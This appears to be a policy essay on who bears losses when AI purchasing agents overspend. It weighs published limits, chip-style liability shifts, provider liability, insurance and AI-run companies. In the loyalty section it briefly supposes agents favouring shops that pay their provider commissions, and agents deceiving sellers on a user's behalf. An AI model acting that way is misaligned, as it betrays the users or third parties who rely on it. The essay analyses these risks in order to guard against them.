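Publishing an agent's limits also weakens its bargaining position. Arbel and colleagues would hide the owner's identity from sellers in ordinary transactions, as card payments can, but that does not hide the budget. Even if the register answered only yes or no to a proposed price, a seller with unlimited queries could find a limit between zero and $10,000 to the nearest $10 in about ten attempts, by halving the range each time. To prevent this, the register would have to accept only queries that carry an order the agent has signed. An agent's permitted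 purposes can reveal more than its spending limit. If an agent is permitted to buy farmland near a particular village, landowners there will guess that someone has plans for it.

Many sellers could not read the limits on an AI agent's authority. A florist with a basic website, for example, has no software for checking them, and a duty to check would give the florist a good reason to turn agents away. Arbel and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could begin with high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, just as banks have to check customers' identities more thoroughly than coffee shops do.

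The history of objects clauses also suggests how businesses would respond. If low limits cause orders to fail, a company can publish a permission to buy "any goods or services" for up to $1 million and keep the real limit of $5,000 in its own software. Providers might make wide permissions the default so that their agents rarely fail at checkout. The published limit would then mean as little as the clause in *Bell Houses*. It would still have some use, because a company that publishes such a permission cannot reasonably complain to a seller who relied on it, but the result would be the insiders-only rule with a register added.

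A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require sellers that accept orders from AI agents in a standard format to obey any spending limit or expiry date that comes with the order in a form their software can read. Sellers would not have to search a register or judge whether an order fits a stated purpose. In the server example, the dealer would bear the loss if the $5,000 ceiling came with the order, and the company would bear it if the ceiling stayed in the company's own software. For card purchases, the payment company could still check the limit, as under AP2. For invoiced purchases, no payment company sees the order before the goods leave, so the buyer would have to either reveal its limit to the seller or go without protection.

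### What happened when shops had to read chips

Wagman proposes setting rules in advance that place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. This gives the party with the best controls a reason to use them. It also makes the risk easier to insure, because an insurer can set a price only if it knows whose loss it is covering. Wagman's precedent is the American card industry's move to chips, which produce a new code for each purchase and so make a copied card hard to use.

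The card networks announced a change in who bore fraud losses in 2011 and 2012, and it took effect in October 2015. If a bank had issued a chip card but the shop had no terminal that could read the chip, the shop, rather than the bank, bore the loss from certain kinds of fraud. If both had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid. Petrol stations had until October 2020. No court had to decide who had been careless, because it was easy to check whether a shop had the right terminal.

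The rule spread the technology. A 2025 Kansas City Fed briefing by Fumiko Hayashi shows that the share of in-person card purchases, excluding prepaid cards, in which a terminal read the card's chip rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Visa figures reported by PaymentsJournal show that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell by 66% between June 2015 and June 2017.

Hayashi's figures on fraud are less encouraging. On debit cards that used networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015. It fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 but had risen to 9.1 cents by 2021. On the networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally ask for a PIN, it fell from 3.2 cents to 1.7. These results are consistent with Visa's, which covered only upgraded shops and ended in 2017, before the rate rose again.

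One likely reason is that the cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals could copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so the terminal would read the stripe instead. The usual explanation, that fraud moved online, has less support. Another Kansas City Fed briefing found no significant increase in online fraud immediately after the change. On the PIN networks, online fraud had risen faster in the two years before the change.

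It is clearer that the losses shifted from one party to another than that they fell. By 2021, shops on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud of all kinds, compared with 4.3 cents for banks. Cardholders were losing 2.5 cents. Hayashi could not establish why cardholders' losses had risen, since the rules protecting them had not changed.

A similar rule could persuade sellers and providers to adopt signed mandates quickly. It might not reduce overspending if an agent could still type a saved card number into an ordinary checkout, the equivalent of the magnetic stripe. It would also be harder to apply than the chip rule. A shop either has a chip terminal or does not, but several people could have prevented an agent from booking a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. If a court has to decide afterwards who could have prevented it most cheaply, the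 rule loses the certainty that made the chip rule attractive.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) tries to restore that certainty by setting out in advance who is liable for each kind of failure. The provider would be liable for actions outside the agent's permission, for ignoring a withdrawn permission and for failing to keep the required logs. The platform on which the agent acts would be liable for refusing valid credentials without good reason. The account holder would be liable for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding a warning. Under these rules, the provider of the purchasing agent would bear the $8,000 loss. The beach hotel case fits none of the categories well, since the agent was arguably within its permission and the family did nothing wrong.

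Somebody also has to impose the rule, and Wagman doubts that the companies now writing standards for AI agents will, because each would prefer that another bear the loss. Card networks could impose the chip rule because shops had to follow it if they wanted to accept cards. The networks could impose a rule on AI agents' card purchases in the same way, but not on the dealer's invoice.

### Making the provider pay

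Provider liability puts the loss on the party that controls the software. It would also do the job that directors' duties do in company law. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes one way courts could impose it without a new statute, which is to treat the customer as the principal and the provider, a legal person, as the agent. The provider would then owe the customer an agent's duties. Sellers might also be able to hold the provider to a promise that it had the customer's authority, as the land agent's estate was held in *Collen v Wright*, and the provider, unlike software, could pay them.

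Providers would presumably state in their terms that they are not anyone's agent. A court can look beyond such wording, but consumers could not be sure of winning that argument, so they would be better off with a statute.

The main objection is that users could blame the agent for their own vague instructions or changes of mind. Users with a guarantee against mistakes also have less reason to set a sensible limit. If an agent makes 200 purchases a year and one in 1,000 exceeds a limit, by an average of $100, the provider can expect to pay $20 a year for that user. If one in 50 does, the provider can expect to pay $400, more than the $240 a user pays each year for a $20 monthly subscription.

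The European Law Institute's model rules for consumers' digital assistants have met similar criticism. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, a speaker named Tang thought that some of the liability rules might be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation. Tang also worried about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. These concerns conflict, because protecting traders leaves more of the loss to divide between the supplier and the consumer.

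The objection is much stronger for vague instructions than for clear ones. Nobody has to interpret a $500 ceiling, an expiry date or a message that withdraws permission. A provider that accepts such a limit and then breaks it should pay for the resulting loss, however careful it was. For a vague instruction, such as the one about the hotel, the user should have to show that the provider was careless. Providers would then have a reason to offer limits that their software can enforce and to stop offering those it cannot. They might also offer fewer limits, so a statute would have to require at least a spending ceiling and a way to withdraw permission. Large businesses can negotiate different terms but consumers cannot, so providers should not be able to exclude this liability in consumer contracts.

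### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would stop an agent from choosing the more expensive of two shops because its provider earns a commission there, which a spending limit cannot do. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but expects business models to change. Once providers earn money from sellers through fees, advertising or paid placement, users will face a conflict of interest that they cannot see. Financial regulators dealt with a similar problem among brokers and advisers by requiring them to disclose conflicts and act in the client's best interest.

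*AI Agents are not ready* points out that each layer of control over an agent can build in commercial preferences that conflict with the user's. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have studied agents' disobedience far more than their loyalty or the position of outsiders.

Loyalty also needs a limit, since an agent devoted entirely to its user might deceive sellers to get a better price. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, argue that agents should be loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them.

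Disloyalty is hard to prove, because the more expensive shop may deliver sooner or have a better returns policy, and a ranking model does not record a motive. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by banning commissions that the user has not agreed to, since an auditor can check for them in the provider's accounts. Even a perfectly enforced duty of loyalty would not settle the dispute between the dealer and the company over the servers, because the agent ordered them by mistake and not out of disloyalty.

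### Insurance, or a fund for the agent

Compulsory insurance would compensate users even if the provider is bankrupt, and insurers would charge more for agents that often exceed their limits. *Delegation Rights* suggests requiring providers of high-risk agents to carry insurance or post a bond before certification. Blycha and colleagues give a reason to pair insurance with strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Businesses may stop using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure that liability.

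Insurance works best when losses are small, numerous and independent. Overspending by AI agents may not be independent, because millions of agents can run on the same model, and one faulty update could make them all misread the same instruction on the same day. Insurers might exclude such events, which are the ones most likely to bankrupt a provider. They would also have few past claims on which to base a price, and small providers might be unable to afford the premiums. Lawmakers could start with modest compulsory cover for breaches of clear limits, because such breaches are easy to verify and the user's own limit shows how much the agent overspent.

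The alternative is to set money aside before anything goes wrong. Roman law let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The slave was not a legal person, but outsiders could generally claim against the master up to the value of the fund. *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, by digitalbytes, proposes a modern version. Under it, the user puts money in a separate account and signs a mandate that limits each payment and the total, so the user knows the most the agent can lose.

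This works well if the agent pays when it orders, but badly if it buys on credit. If the law limited the dealer's claim to a $25,000 fund, the dealer would be $15,000 short of the price of the servers and would have to check the balance before shipping. By then the agent might have promised the same $25,000 to someone else.

### Companies for AI agents to run

Some proposals would put the agent's business inside a separate company. Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Every act would need the A-corp's digital certificate, and a public record would name the owners. Its best feature is that a seller would always know whom to sue. An A-corp could not argue that one of its AI agents had acted ultra vires, because the law would recognise only the A-corp itself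 as the actor.

The main objection is that the defendant may have no money. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns that making a machine liable is an empty formality if the machine owns nothing, and that people could use it to avoid liability themselves. Suppose an A-corp with $3,000 orders $40,000 of computing time and uses it. The contract binds the A-corp, but the seller recovers at most $3,000, because Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' liability to what they have invested. They expect this protection to encourage people to use A-corps, and would accept wider liability if experience showed the need for it. In large transactions, sellers could also check the A-corp's capital instead of the agent's authority, and refuse to deal if the capital is too low.

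Chesterman would rather strengthen existing law by making software traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security against harm. He accepts that people could set up companies for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability is transparent and the ordinary rules of company law apply.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) comes closest to reviving the objects clause. An AI system would run an operating company owned by a holding company that a person controls. The holding company could veto decisions and shut the system down. The operating company's articles would state its purposes and prohibit certain activities, including weapons development and anything that contradicts the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Half of the operating company's profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance and the possible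 recognition of artificial entities. The AI system would be suspended if it departed from the company's stated purposes systematically and without justification. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

A seller could hardly judge whether an order for servers contradicts the Sustainable Development Goals, which are far vaguer than the carriage maker's objects in *Ashbury*. If such a clause made contracts void, it would repeat the mistake of ultra vires in a worse form. It probably would not have that effect in the European Union, where the law has generally protected outsiders from limits in a company's objects since a 1968 directive. The clause can still work as an instruction to the people in charge, and suspending the system is a better sanction than leaving a supplier unpaid.

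Brensing responds to the fear of a liability shield by arguing that the holding company keeps ultimate liability and that courts can look behind a company used to evade the law. But a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, and courts rarely make exceptions. A cautious seller would therefore ask the holding company for a written guarantee. The seller would then be relying on a human-controlled company with assets, and the AI system's own company would add little protection.

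### Councils and charities

Among the users in these examples, ultra vires applies directly only to the town council, whose purchases may still be void if they fall outside its statutory powers. Lawmakers should not also void purchases that only exceed the council's internal limits. An agent that spends $640 on toner when its limit is $500 has broken an instruction, and the council can bear that loss as a company would.

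The case for stricter rules is stronger if they apply before a council makes a contract. In the swaps cases, the risk that a contract would be void did not deter councils that believed they were acting lawfully. Claims after the event are also weaker against government because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, legal immunities often protect officials and the state. They would therefore require AI agents in government to be designed to refuse illegal actions. They are mainly concerned with serious abuses of power, but the same approach suits spending.

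Software cannot reliably decide what a council's powers are, since even the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed about Hammersmith council's power to enter into swaps. But it can follow a list of routine purchases approved by the council's lawyers and refer everything else to a person. Suppliers of anything on the list should then be able to enforce their contracts without checking the council's powers. They would need to check only for unusual purchases, when a lawyer's fee is easier to justify.

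Charities already have a workable rule, which depends on whether the price was fair and what the outsider actually knew, but AI agents could disrupt it. If a hospice's agent adds the words "for patient care only" to an order for $40,000 of servers, the dealer's software receives a warning that nobody at the dealer reads. A court might treat that as knowledge, which would give sellers a reason to reject any mandate that mentions a purpose. The hospice could avoid the problem by sending a spending limit and a list of permitted products, which the dealer's software can check without determining what counts as patient care.
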